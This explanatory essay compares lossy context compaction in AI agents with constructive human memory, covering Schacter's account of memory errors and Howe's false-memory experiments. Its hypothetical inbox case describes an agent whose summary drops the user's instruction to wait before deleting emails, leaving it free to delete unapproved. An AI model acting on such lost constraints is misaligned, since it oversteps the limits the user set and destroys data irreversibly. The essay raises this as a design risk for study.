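# Constructive memory and lossy context compaction: is the loss useful?

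## What is context compaction, and why compare it with human memory?

Context compaction replaces an AI agent's accumulated history with a shorter text, usually a summary, and the agent continues working from that text. Agents that work for hours need it because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Compaction is lossy, meaning that the original history can't be rebuilt from the shorter text alone, and the agent may later need some of the lost information.

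Human memory is lossy too, and psychologists have a well-developed account of why. They hold that people assemble recollections from fragments and general knowledge rather than replaying recordings of past events. The psychologist Daniel Schacter has argued that many of the resulting errors come from processes that people are better off having. Whether a similar defence applies to compaction depends a good deal on what a compacting agent does with its history.

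### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading its context, acting through tools and reading the results. A program called the harness keeps the loop going. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole, longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

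The model keeps no information about the task between calls, so each new prompt contains the previous one plus whatever has happened since. When the user sends a follow-up message, the loop starts again with the entire earlier conversation in the prompt.

This growth is limited by the context window, the largest amount of text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), that the model can read in one call. Current windows hold about 100,000 to 1 million tokens, or roughly 150 to 2,500 pages of dense text (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026, *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*). But a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and any of them may return a whole file or a long error log. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of several hundred thousand tokens per run on tests in which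 an agent rebuilds a program from scratch or trains a small language model. Developers also have a reason to shorten the history before the window is full, since models reason less well over very long inputs.

### One compaction, step by step

The harness or the model provider's server usually starts compaction when the prompt's token count reaches a threshold. Salle and colleagues put the usual threshold at 90 to 95 per cent of the context window, and Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses 90 per cent by default. Anthropic's developer guide *Compaction* instead gives a fixed threshold of 150,000 tokens, which a developer can lower to 50,000.

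Once the prompt crosses the threshold, the compactor produces the shorter text. The compactor is a model with a prompt, or sometimes just a rule. In most products, the model is the same one that has been doing the task. It receives the history and a request for a summary. In its default request, Anthropic explains that the summary will replace the raw history and tells the model to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The request doesn't explicitly mention the user's standing instructions, though a careful model might count them as helpful. Developers can replace the request with their own, and Anthropic's sample replacement focuses on code snippets, variable names and technical decisions.

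The summary then replaces the history. Anthropic's server puts it in a marked block and ignores every message before that block, even if the developer keeps sending them. In the standard setup that Salle and colleagues describe, the model resumes from a fresh context that holds the system prompt (the instructions an agent's maker places at the start of every call), the summary, and an instruction to continue.

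After that, the history grows until it reaches the threshold again. The second compaction summarizes the first summary plus whatever has happened since, not the original record. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, found this design in six widely used agents, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. A fact that the first summary left out can therefore return only if the agent finds it again, say in a file. By the fifth compaction, the summary of a session's opening hour has itself been summarized several times. Codex warns users that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

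The full record usually still exists. Harnesses commonly store the whole transcript, and the bottleneck is what the model can read in one call, not what a disk can hold. So why not go back to the transcript each time and write a fresh summary from it? Tirmazi and colleagues work out the cost for a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history and a 100,000-token summary. At the prices of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, each fresh summary would cost $13, and writing it would take about 26 minutes. Reusing earlier computation could bring down the cost of reading the history but not the cost of writing the summary. Most agents therefore go forward from the last summary, and the transcript sits in storage unread. (Some designs do tell the agent where the file is, so that it can look things up.)

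The compactor also has to choose what to keep before anyone knows the next question, a constraint that Tirmazi and colleagues build into their formal model. In their worked example, a user asks Codex to fix an error in a file. The agent reads the file, patches a line and runs the tests, and the long test output pushes the prompt past the threshold. The compactor now has to divide limited space between the user's request, the decision about the fix and the details of the failed test. The agent may never finish the repair if the test details are lost, and it may lose track of having settled on a fix if the decision is dropped.

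Products differ in how much users can control or inspect compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now encourages developers to use compaction on demand. The application then chooses when to compact, and can keep the last few turns word for word while summarizing only older ones. In the first version of compaction in Codex, according to Bolin, the user typed a command and the agent continued from a summary in ordinary text. Codex now compacts automatically through a service that returns an encrypted item, along with any pieces of the earlier conversation it has retained. OpenAI describes the item as opaque and not meant for people to interpret, and a user cannot read it to check whether it still contains a particular instruction.

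Other tools don't summarize, but delete the oldest messages or blank out only old tool results. Deletion can mislead by omission, but every remaining sentence was in the original. The comparison with human memory is most useful for summarizers, because they write new sentences that can be wrong.

Cim and colleagues had four open-weight models summarize histories of different lengths. The summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens for histories of about 2,000 tokens, and about 3,000 tokens, or 3 per cent of the original, for histories of about 98,000. Asking for a very detailed summary instead of a concise one barely changed the length. When Cim and colleagues repeated the same request on the same history ten times, the summaries varied in length and content, generally more so for long histories. The models were small by current standards, and the material was question answering and long dialogues,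 so the exact percentages may not hold for the strongest coding agents.

### Episodes, gist and construction

Psychologists divide the memories that people can put into words into episodic and semantic memory, as *Remembering what did not happen*, a paper on hypnosis and false memories, explains in its background section. Episodic memory is memory of particular events, with their time and place, such as what someone ate for breakfast today. Semantic memory is general knowledge detached from the events in which the person learned it, such as the fact that toast burns. An agent's trajectory, the full record of its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results, closely resembles episodic memory. A summary line such as "the tests in this project need a running database" is more like semantic memory, because it is useful without a record of how the agent found that out, probably through a failed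 test.

Gist is the general meaning of an experience without its exact details. A typical summary is mostly gist, with a few exact items such as file names.

Constructive memory assembles a recollection from stored fragments and general knowledge. *Re-conceptualizing free will for the 21st century* collects several kinds of evidence for it. People remember things that never happened, they merge parts of several episodes into one, and their memory of an event apparently changes each time they recall it, as current information gets mixed in. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett attributed the errors he observed to schemas, stored patterns of how events of a kind usually go. A schema organizes experience so that people can use it, and according to *Defending the narrative self*, Schacter thinks the modern findings vindicate that idea.

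The standard laboratory illustration of constructive memory is the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) task. An experimenter presents a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream", but leaves out "sleep". When asked afterwards which words they saw or heard, many people include "sleep".

In *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, the philosopher Sarah Robins distinguishes the DRM error from cases in which researchers lead someone to remember a childhood event that never happened. In those cases, the person has no event to retain anything from. The DRM error, on Robins's view, depends on successfully retaining the list. Someone who had kept nothing of it would have no more reason to come up with "sleep" than with "bicycle", so the mistake is a sign that the person extracted the theme.

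A compactor could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose an agent opens, edits and saves a file, and the compactor adds a test run to the summary because sessions like this usually include one. The summary would preserve the gist of the session but include an event that never happened. The error would then be written down, and the agent would treat it as a record of what happened for the rest of the work.

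### An inbox, and three claims about loss

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to go through an overfull inbox and suggest emails to delete, but to delete nothing until the user agrees. The agent has tools for opening and deleting emails. It opens several hundred, and their contents accumulate in its context. When the context reaches 100,000 tokens, the harness compacts the history into a 2,000-token summary, a reduction well within the range that Cim and colleagues measured.

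Suppose the summary includes these details: most of the clutter is shop newsletters, which the user never opens; receipts are worth keeping for tax purposes; and about 300 emails are candidates for deletion. But it leaves out the instruction to wait for the user's agreement. The agent now has a list of unwanted emails and a delete tool, with no instruction to wait in its context.

After the compaction, the agent can still recover the full text of the newsletters by opening them again in the mailbox, but it cannot recover the instruction, which existed only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues make the same point about coding agents, which can re-read their own files after a compaction but cannot re-read a rule that appeared only in the context. (If someone had put the rule in the system prompt, it would have been included in every call.) A standing instruction about how the agent may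 do the task is a side constraint, and researchers have tested compactors on one almost identical to this.

Calling such losses useful can mean different things. The strongest claim is that the loss itself improves the agent's work. On this view, the agent would sort the next hundred emails better because the wording of the last several hundred no longer clutters its context. If so, giving the agent the full record back would make its work worse, even if this added no expense or reading time.

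A more modest claim is that the loss is a tolerable by-product of a useful process. The agent could not continue without summarizing, which may also push the compactor to state a general rule about newsletters. Losing the details helps nobody, and the user would happily keep them if nothing else had to be given up, but the benefits of summarizing outweigh the loss.

The loss may instead be a defect with no worthwhile benefit. The sentence about waiting for agreement takes up perhaps ten tokens. A better compactor could have kept it within the same 2,000 tokens by describing the newsletters a little more briefly.

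Each claim needs different evidence. The claim that the loss is useful requires evidence that restoring the lost material does harm. The claim that it is a by-product requires a benefit from summarizing that no process using as few resources delivers without the loss. The claim that it is a defect requires only a better summary of the same length. All three may be true of different parts of the same summary, so judging compaction as a whole could easily obscure a bad loss among several good ones.

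Compaction can help an agent generalize. It can reduce several hundred emails to a few rules about senders and receipts, which also apply to emails that have not yet arrived. But the agent can lose its commitments, self-knowledge and goals. Its commitment here is the promise to wait for the user's agreement. Its self-knowledge includes which emails it opened and which it judged by their subject lines, which the user may well ask about before agreeing to anything. Its goal was to suggest deletions, and if the summary records this as "clean up the inbox", the agent will continue with a different goal.

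## Why does Schacter trace memory errors to useful processes?

In a 1999 article and a 2001 book, Schacter sorted the ways human memory goes wrong into seven "sins" and argued that each is a by-product of an otherwise useful feature of memory, rather than a design flaw. The sins are transience (forgetting over time), absent-mindedness (lapses of attention), blocking (failing to retrieve something still in memory), misattribution (giving a memory the wrong source), suggestibility (forming memories from other people's suggestions), bias (recalling the past in line with present beliefs and feelings) and persistence (being unable to stop recalling something disturbing).

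Persistence is the simplest example. People tend to keep a vivid, lasting memory of a life-threatening event, which can help them survive similar dangers, but the memory may also intrude for years. In *Memory: sins and virtues* (2013), Schacter treats such intrusions, which contribute to post-traumatic stress disorder, as a by-product of a useful feature of memory.

The general argument runs like this:

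1. A process in memory does something useful for the person.
2. In doing so, the same process also produces a certain kind of error.
3. The usefulness is worth the cost of the errors.
4. So the error is a by-product of a useful process, and the fact that people make it doesn't show that human memory is badly designed.

Schacter doesn't always spell out the third premise, but the argument depends on it, because a process could be useful, produce errors and still do more harm than good.

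At first he based the argument mainly on reasoning about what memory is for. In *The seven sins of memory* (2022), an update to his 2001 book, he acknowledges that there was little experimental evidence for it when the book came out. In *Memory distortion*, Schacter, Guerin and St Jacques (2011) gathered the evidence published since then and built the case around three kinds of error. They were arguing against the common view that memory is simply unreliable. They quote the psychologists Anderson and Milson, who had considered human memory as a model for artificial intelligence in the 1980s and kept hearing from AI researchers that nobody would want a system with a memory like that.

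### Imagining an event and then remembering it

People who imagine an event sometimes become more confident that it happened to them, and some come to remember it in detail. Psychologists call this imagination inflation. Mazzoni and Memon tested it in the United Kingdom with two events: having a dentist extract a tooth, which is common, and having a nurse remove a skin sample from the little finger. Nobody performs the second procedure in the UK, so any memory of it had to be false. They compared imagining an event with reading about it, to separate the effect of imagination from that of exposure to the idea. Imagining an event strengthened people's belief that it had happened more than reading about it did. About 30 per cent of those who imagined the skin sample being taken came to remember it, four times the rate among those who had only read about it.

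The usual explanation is a failure of source monitoring, which is how people tell what happened from what they only imagined. Gonsalves and colleagues scanned the brains of people who were reading the names of objects and imagining each one. Participants then saw a photograph of the object after half of the names and a blank screen after the rest. They later claimed to have seen photographs of some objects they had only imagined. Brain regions involved in visual imagery had been especially active while they imagined those objects, which suggests that vividly imagining something leaves a memory much like that of seeing it.

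Schacter accepts that source monitoring plays a key role here. He adds that people have to make this difficult distinction because they use many of the same mental processes to remember the past and imagine the future.

### The constructive episodic simulation hypothesis

The future rarely repeats the past exactly, so a store of complete recordings would be poorly suited to thinking about it. Schacter and Addis (2007), in *The cognitive neuroscience of constructive memory*, proposed that people imagine future events by recombining pieces of past experiences. For example, someone planning to have her new boss over for dinner can combine her memories of the boss and of her own kitchen to picture the evening, and notice that there aren't enough chairs.

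The constructive episodic simulation hypothesis says that remembering and imagining draw on similar information, mostly from episodic memory, and use similar processes. This lets people try out several versions of an event without acting on any of them, but it also means they sometimes combine the wrong pieces of information when they recall the past, or mistake an imagined event for a real one.

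Some of the evidence comes from brain scans in an early study from Schacter's laboratory, which he describes in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's interview *Putting Together the Puzzle of Adaptive Constructive Memory* (2019). People saw a word and either recalled a past experience or imagined a future one. Both tasks increased activity in a common network of regions, which overlaps with the network that is active when people rest and let their minds wander. Other evidence comes from people who have trouble with both remembering and imagining. Older adults recall past events and imagine future ones in less detail than young adults do, and people with depression or schizophrenia show a similar pattern.

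Amnesia seems to offer the most direct test of whether imagining depends on episodic memory. If it does, people who have lost episodic memory should have trouble imagining. Researchers have reported that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for episodic memory, struggle to imagine fictitious scenes and future events. But *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) discusses a patient, P01, who had lost half the volume of both hippocampi and had severe amnesia for past events, yet performed normally on the imagination tasks. P01 could still recognize some things, and the remaining hippocampal tissue still became active during scans, so perhaps P01 had enough hippocampal function left to imagine normally.

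People may also be able to imagine a good deal from general knowledge. *The Pivotal Role of Semantic Memory in Remembering the Past* uses evidence from dementia and related diseases to argue that semantic memory is integral even to personal memories. A patient who remembers hardly any particular days at the beach might still build a convincing beach scene from knowing what beaches are like. If so, the hypothesis puts too much weight on episodic memory, although memory and imagination could remain closely linked. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, reviewed evidence from patients, scans and behaviour and still found close links between the processes.

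The first premise requires that imagining the future be useful, but Schacter (2012), in *Adaptive constructive processes and the future of memory*, takes seriously the evidence that people are bad at it. They misjudge how happy events will make them, and they underestimate how long tasks will take, an error known as the planning fallacy. Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. In 1976, people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning the US presidential election became more likely to predict that he would, and the predictions of people who imagined Gerald Ford winning shifted towards Ford.

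Some of these bad predictions come from inaccurate memories. Someone who remembers that last year's tax return took an hour, when it actually took the whole afternoon, will set aside too little time this year. This is awkward for the argument, because the memory error harms prediction, which is supposed to make such errors worthwhile.

Imagining the future can also help. Taylor and colleagues asked some students to imagine themselves studying for an exam and others to imagine how good a high grade would feel. Those who imagined studying started earlier, studied for longer and got better grades. Benoit and colleagues found that people who pictured spending money in a pub on a future evening were more willing to wait for a larger sum, such as $70 in 90 days instead of $50 now. Schacter concludes that imagining the future helps when the imagined version includes the features that will matter,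 and misleads when it leaves them out.

### Remembering the theme of a list

Roediger and McDermott, who revived the DRM task (the word-list test with the missing "sleep") in 1995, found false recognition rates of around 80 per cent. Like Robins, Schacter takes the error as a sign that people retained the theme. He adds that keeping themes and meanings lets people generalize to new cases, though the same tendency causes errors when they are tested on exact words.

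Outside the laboratory, a theme is often a setting, such as an office. In one experiment, people spent about ten minutes in an office and then tried to recall what was in it. They often listed objects that offices usually contain but this one didn't. Knowing what offices usually contain led to these mistakes, but in most offices it helps people know what to expect and where to look.

Aminoff and colleagues traced this kind of error to the moment of learning. They showed people pairs of objects, some from a shared setting, such as a bulldozer and a yellow construction cone, and some unrelated, such as a camera and scissors. The next day, they tested people's recognition of the objects and mixed in new ones, including some that fit an earlier setting, such as a construction helmet. Activity during learning in brain regions that help process settings predicted who would later falsely recognize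 such objects.

Patients with amnesia provide the most interesting support. Schacter and colleagues cite several studies in which people with damage to the medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus, made fewer of these false recognitions than healthy people. This suggests that a person needs a reasonably healthy memory to make the errors, since they should increase when memory fails if they were just a sign of that failure. The studies don't show that the errors are harmless, or that picking up the theme was worth making them.

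Brain scans also support this explanation. Many of the regions active when people correctly recognize something are also active when they falsely recognize something similar. Garoff-Eaton and colleagues found this overlap when people falsely recognized shapes that resembled ones they had studied, but not when they claimed to recognize unrelated shapes, probably by guessing. So gist errors, unlike guesses, seem to come from the processes behind true recognition. Researchers have also asked whether false memories can themselves be useful, for instance in solving word puzzles, rather than just by-products of useful processes.

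The evidence on sleep is less consistent. Payne and colleagues found that sleep increased false recall of the missing theme word more than it increased recall of the studied words, as would be expected if sleep helps people extract themes. Other studies found hardly any effect, or found less false recognition after sleep.

### Taking new information into an old memory

In misinformation experiments, people witness an event and later receive false information about it, which many of them then report as part of the event. Schacter and colleagues connect this error to memory updating. A person who remembers where a friend lives needs to revise that memory when the friend moves, but the same ability to revise memories also allows false information to be added to them.

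Edelson and colleagues distinguished lasting changes in memory from answers given only out of politeness. Participants watched a film together. Three days later, each worked alone to answer questions about it, and they made few errors. Four days after that, they answered again in a brain scanner while seeing what they believed were the other viewers' answers, some of which the researchers had made up. Many participants now gave wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly before.

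The researchers then told participants that the other viewers' answers had been random and tested them again. Participants corrected some of their mistakes, but others persisted. In the scanner, the medial temporal lobes had been more active during the errors that persisted than during the temporary ones, which suggests that people had stored the false answer and hadn't just gone along with the group. The experiment supports the link between the error and new learning. It doesn't test whether that learning is usually worth having, but this is plausible, since the accounts of several people who saw the same film are normally good evidence of what was in it.

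Reconsolidation is one theory of how updating works. It holds that recalling a memory makes it unstable, so that it has to settle again, possibly with new material included. Hupbach and colleagues had people learn a set of objects and, two days later, a second set. Some people were reminded of the first set just before learning the second. Everyone tried to recall the first set another two days later, and those who had been reminded included more objects from the second. They didn't make the opposite mistake of moving objects from the first set into the second, so they hadn't simply lost track of which object belonged where.

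Later studies of memory updating have found similar errors. *Controlling unwanted memories* describes an experiment in which Wichert and colleagues reminded people of pictures from a week earlier and then had them learn new ones. Learning the new pictures three times instead of once led to more intrusions and less accurate memory of the originals.

But *Mechanisms of Memory Updating* disputes the explanation. In its experiments on learning two sets of items, the one-way mixing appeared only when participants were in the same mood on all three days. Reconsolidation theory doesn't explain why mood would matter. People may link what they learn to their mood at the time, so that the same mood later brings both sets to mind. The original memory might then be intact, and the mistake would happen during recall. The error would still come from a useful process, but that process would be using one's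 present state as a cue rather than updating memory. The result isn't decisive because it depends partly on finding no effect when moods differed, which could have happened for many reasons.

Researchers have also revised their estimates of how often suggestion creates real memories. In 2015, Shaw and Porter reported that 70 per cent of their student participants developed a false memory of committing a crime as a teenager, after interviews that used visualization and social pressure. In 2018, Wade and colleagues re-scored the results, distinguishing more strictly between remembering an event and believing that it happened. By Schacter's account, the figure fell to between 25 and 30 per cent, about the same as in earlier studies. Many of the reclassified participants had accepted what an interviewer told them and speculated about the details. That is still a serious error, but trust in other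 people explains it better than any special feature of memory does.

### Does memory have to make these errors?

Shared brain regions help to explain why people can confuse memory and imagination, but they don't show that this confusion is inevitable. Someone who keeps cleaning fluid and cooking oil in the same cupboard might mix them up, though labels would remove most of that risk. Overlap in brain scans therefore can't establish the stronger claim in *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* that a constructive system "will inevitably produce omissions and distortions".

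A better test is to make people use the supposedly useful process more and see whether their errors increase. In the 2019 interview, Schacter said that he and Addis had no such direct evidence when they first proposed their hypothesis. Several experiments have since provided some, including his own work with Carpenter on how people connect overlapping events. Dewhurst, Anderson and colleagues found in *Adaptive false memory* (2016) that imagining future scenarios increased false memories in the DRM task.

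They also discuss an experiment by Howe and Derbish, who asked people to rate how relevant words would be to survival, for example if they were stranded in a foreign grassland. These people later recognized more of the words they had rated, but also falsely recognized more words they hadn't seen, than people who had rated words for pleasantness or relevance to moving house. The benefit and the errors increased together, as the by-product account predicts. Klein and colleagues, whose work Schacter reviews, attribute much or perhaps all of the memory benefit of survival scenarios to planning.

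Evidence on stored detail suggests that a memory could sometimes have the benefit without the errors. Brady and colleagues showed people 2,896 pictures for three seconds each. Afterwards, people could often tell which of two very similar versions they had seen, such as a bread box with the loaf inside and one with the loaf outside.

Guerin and colleagues then looked at what happens to such details during a gist error. They gave 30 people a choice of three pictures and let them reject all three as new. When a picture that merely resembled a studied one appeared with two unrelated pictures, people often chose it by mistake. When it appeared with the studied picture, they overwhelmingly chose correctly, so they must have kept the details that separated the two. Without the studied picture, they lacked a cue good enough to retrieve those details, and closer attention didn't make up for it. When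 two similar pictures appeared without the original, people looked at the relevant details and still made many mistakes.

In this case at least, people had kept both the details and the gist, and made the error because they used only the gist. This resembles a compacted agent that works from the summary while its full transcript is on disk, except that the person may come across the original picture again by chance. The finding also weakens the idea that people must lose detail to have the gist. Schacter and colleagues say it is unknown whether the same holds for other memory errors.

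LePort and colleagues studied 30 people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can recall their everyday lives in extraordinary detail. They remembered no more than other people about events from the past week, but considerably more about events from a month, a year or ten years before. Human memory can therefore work with much less forgetting than most people have. The participants did score higher on obsessive–compulsive tendencies, though, which may partly explain their recall, since they seem to go over their memories repeatedly.

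An error that is a by-product of a useful process can still be worth fixing, and some errors have simple remedies. Students whose minds wander during a lecture remember less of it, and short quizzes during the lecture reduce the wandering and help them retain more. Parents have forgotten a baby in the back seat of a hot car when their routine changed and nothing reminded them that the child was there, and manufacturers now sell alarms that provide a reminder. In both cases, people can remove much of the error without giving up the attention or the habits that led to it.

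### Errors that go with poor functioning

Several studies have linked memory errors to poorer mental functioning, whereas one might expect the opposite if errors come from useful processes. Zhu and colleagues linked low intelligence to more false memories after misinformation, and Goodman and colleagues linked symptoms of post-traumatic stress to false memories in a version of the DRM task with trauma-related words. People prone to dissociation, meaning disruptions of consciousness, also make more errors of several kinds.

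Schacter grants that such findings seem to cast doubt on his view. He replies that other evidence connects some distortions, particularly gist errors, with useful processes. Besides the brain scans, he cites a study by Dewhurst and colleagues in which performance on a word-association test of creative thinking predicted how susceptible people were to the DRM illusion.

The reply narrows the claim more than it answers the objection, because it doesn't explain why people with low intelligence scores would make more errors. One explanation is that a false memory usually occurs when some process produces a false idea and source monitoring then fails to catch it. People who are good at picking up themes could make more errors than average because they produce more false ideas, and people with poor monitoring could do so because they let more of them through.

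Schacter could accept this, since he already holds that monitoring failures contribute to false recognition and imagination inflation. But it would weaken his argument, because some of the errors would then be ordinary monitoring failures, and a person with better monitoring could make fewer errors while keeping the benefits of imagination and generalization.

### What the claim leaves out

In 2012, Schacter defined an adaptive constructive process as one that does useful work in memory and thought but produces errors as a consequence. In this definition, "adaptive" describes the process. His wording is less careful elsewhere, as when he wrote in 2013 that false recognition errors can be seen as adaptive, but the reason he gave is that they reflect useful information the person has kept. When someone falsely recognizes the word "sleep" as part of a list, the useful part is knowing that the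 list was about sleep.

He also makes no claim about evolution. In biology, an adaptation is a feature that natural selection produced. Psychologists often use "adaptive" for anything beneficial, whatever its origin, and Schacter and colleagues say the data don't show which sense fits the memory errors they discuss. They mention a stricter test by McKay and Dennett, who looked for false beliefs that natural selection might have favoured directly. McKay and Dennett accepted only one kind, people's unrealistically positive views of themselves.

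The argument doesn't cover every false memory. Schacter and colleagues set aside confabulation, in which people with brain damage produce false memories because normal processes have broken down. They also don't present their three kinds of error as a complete list.

On Schacter's account, a memory error can come from a useful process and still benefit no one. Mistaken eyewitnesses played a part in more than three quarters of the first 250 cases in which DNA evidence cleared someone of a crime. A witness gains nothing from identifying the wrong man, and the man may spend decades in prison. In *Memory Sins in Applied Settings* (2022), Schacter writes that the sins can have serious consequences but don't reflect fundamental defects of memory. The two claims are compatible because the second is about the process across all the occasions on which people use it.

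## Can a false memory help someone solve a problem?

Schacter's argument can hold even if a particular memory error helps nobody. The psychologist Mark Howe and his collaborators go further and claim that false memories can themselves be useful. If they are right, correcting someone's false memory could sometimes make her worse at a task. The strongest claim about useful loss requires this kind of evidence.

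### Lists with a hidden answer

Howe, Garner and colleagues (2010), in *Can False Memories Prime Problem Solutions?*, combined the DRM task with a puzzle in which people look for a word that goes with each of three given words. For "apple", "family" and "house", the answer is "tree". Forty-two students each heard four lists of 15 related words. After each list, they counted backwards for 30 seconds and then recalled as many words as they could. They then had up to a minute for each of eight puzzles, four of which had as their answer the word missing from a list they had heard, while the other four had no such list.

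The students falsely recalled the missing word 56 per cent of the time. When they did, they then solved 65 per cent of the matching puzzles, compared with 45 per cent when they had heard the list but not recalled the missing word, and 48 per cent when there had been no list. They were also faster, averaging 31 seconds instead of about 44. So hearing the list seemed to help only if it produced the false memory.

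This comparison has a weakness because Howe and colleagues could randomly assign the lists but couldn't control which missing words people would recall. A word that comes easily to someone's mind might turn up both in her recall and in her answer to the puzzle, even if the list contributed nothing. But if this fully explained the result, people should have done clearly worse on the puzzles whose answers they hadn't falsely recalled than on the puzzles without a list, because the easy ones would be missing from the first group. They did about equally well on both. A safer estimate of the lists' effect leaves out the recall test and is smaller. Students solved 55 per cent of the puzzles with a list and 48 per cent of those without.

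Saying the missing word aloud during the recall test might also have helped, so Howe and colleagues repeated the experiment without that test. Students still solved more problems with the lists (53 per cent) than without them (39 per cent). Only 11 students took part, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Howe, Garner and colleagues (2010), in *A Brighter Side to Memory Illusions*, tested 30 eleven-year-olds and 30 adults. One of the children's lists was the familiar one with "bed", "rest" and "awake", which leaves out "sleep". Its puzzle was to find the word that links "walk", "beauty" and "over", which is also "sleep". Children falsely recalled the missing words less often than adults did (52 against 68 per cent), but both groups solved the puzzles better when they had falsely recalled the missing word.

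### Analogies, and the comparison with true memories

These puzzles are a kind of word association, so the experiments may show only that one association task helps with another. In *Priming Children's and Adults' Analogical Problem Solutions with True and False Memories*, Howe, Threadgold and colleagues (2013) instead used analogies such as "hat is to head as sock is to what?" They also put the answer first on some of the lists, so that people could have a true memory of it.

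Almost everyone solved these easy analogies, so only speed could differ. People were faster when they had falsely recalled the answer, taking 2.7 seconds on average, compared with 3.9 seconds when they had heard no related list. When they had correctly recalled an answer that was on the list, they took 4.4 seconds, which was not reliably different from their time with no related list.

That result is surprising, and the experiment was small, with 25 children and 16 adults. Earlier work on simpler tasks suggests the opposite. McDermott found that the missing words helped people complete word fragments, but that words they had studied helped more. Howe and colleagues suggest that people remember a word better if they produce it themselves than if an experimenter supplies it. Wilkinson and Howe (2012), in *Negatively valenced false memories can and do have positive consequences*, also say that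 false memories help more with word puzzles after a week, because true memories decline while false ones tend to persist. They take this comparison from a conference talk that was not peer reviewed, *False memories trump true ones as problem solving primes after a delay* (Howe, Wilkinson and Monaghan, 2012).

In the analogy "hat is to head as sock is to what?", "sock" suggests "foot" even to someone who ignores the first pair. Howe, Garner and colleagues (2015), in *Priming analogical reasoning with false memories*, therefore wrote analogies whose terms hardly bring the answer to mind, such as "peace is to dove as courage is to lion". They also wrote analogies in which the obvious association is wrong, and had people choose from four options. In "fur is to bear as bark is to what?", the mention of an animal suggests "dog", but the answer is "tree", because bark covers a tree as fur covers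 a bear.

The table gives the percentage of problems that people solved in four of the experiments with a recall test. It leaves out the easy analogies, which almost everyone solved with or without a list.

| Problems | Missing word falsely recalled | List heard, missing word not recalled | No related list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles, adults | 65 | 45 | 48 |
| Word puzzles, children and adults | 86 | 67 | 64 |
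| Analogies with few associative clues | 94 | 60 | 62 |
| Analogies with a misleading association | 89 | 69 | 62 |

The pattern is consistent, although in the two analogy experiments people falsely recalled the missing word only 26 and 34 per cent of the time, so the highest figures come from fairly few answers. With the misleading analogies, false memories didn't make people faster overall. When Howe and colleagues divided the participants into fast and slow solvers, the slow ones seemed to speed up. But the researchers made this division after seeing the data, using people's times on the problems without a list. Some people will have been put in the slow group because of bad luck on those problems, and would have looked faster on the others anyway.

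Howe is an author of all these experiments, so replication by an independent group would add a good deal.

### Does the person have to believe it?

Someone who falsely remembers "sleep" has the word in mind and believes it was on the list. Only the belief is mistaken, and she doesn't obviously need it to solve a puzzle.

The usual explanation of the benefit is spreading activation. Hearing "bed" makes related words, including "sleep", slightly easier to bring to mind, and each related word on the list adds to the effect. "Sleep" is then easier to find later as the word that links "walk", "beauty" and "over". *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* attributes the DRM error to this spread of activation together with poor monitoring of what comes to mind at the test. A person with good monitoring could therefore have the activation without the error.

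Howe's group mostly accepts that the help comes from activation. In the experiment with children, Howe and colleagues call the recall test a "proxy measure" of how active the missing word has become. On this reading, false recall identifies the people in whom the list activated the word most, and the mistaken belief itself doesn't help them solve the problem.

The comparison with true memories also counts against the idea that believing a word was on the list helps people solve the problem. People who correctly recalled an answer from the list held this belief too, but they were no faster. Activation does not easily explain this result either, because their lists contained eleven related words that should have made the answer more active.

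Howe, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016), in *On the Adaptive Function of Children's and Adults' False Memories*, tested whether the help comes while people hear the lists or during the later memory test. Some participants heard the related lists and took no memory test. Others heard unrelated lists and then saw the answers among the 56 words of a recognition test. With the related lists, people solved 89 per cent of the matching puzzles and 54 per cent of the rest. Seeing the answers in the test produced a much smaller gain, from 51 to 63 per cent, and in a similar experiment with 48 students it produced none. This fits the activation account, since reading a word once in a long test probably activates it less than hearing ten words related to it. It doesn't rule out a role for belief, because people who only saw the answer in the test had less reason to think it had been on a list.

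If activation explains the benefit, lists whose words are more strongly associated with the missing word should help more. In their first study, Howe and colleagues found correlations in that direction, but they were not statistically significant, which was very unlikely with only eight lists. According to the 2016 study, gist explains the benefit less well than activation does. The gist of a list with "sour", "sugar" and "bitter" is something like "things that taste sweet", which is not much help with "heart", "shop" and "tooth". If this is right, the experiments lend little support to the idea that keeping the gist and dropping the details makes people better at new problems, because they concern how easily a single word comes to mind.

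The false belief might still matter indirectly. Howe and colleagues suggest that rejecting the missing word during recall may push its activation below the level at which it helps. People who avoid the error would then lose the benefit too. Researchers should be able to test this by telling people, after the recall test, which of their words had not been on the list, and only then giving them the puzzles. If they still solved more puzzles, the benefit wouldn't depend on the belief.

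Even a real benefit might not be common outside the laboratory. The experimenters chose every list so that its missing word would be the answer to a later problem, and false memories in ordinary life are not matched to problems in this way. Howe and Garner (2018), in *Can false memories prime alternative solutions to ambiguous problems?*, found that false memories can steer people towards the less usual of two correct answers, and presumably they could steer someone towards a wrong answer too. Howe's group expects the benefit to be greatest when survival is at stake. *Positive consequences of false memories* reports that lists of survival-related words led to more false memories than neutral lists, and that these false memories helped more with the puzzles. Garner and Howe (2014), in *False memories from survival processing make better primes for problem-solving*, make a similar claim about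 thinking of words in terms of survival. But the problems were still word puzzles, not real threats to survival.

### A correct inference that leaves errors behind

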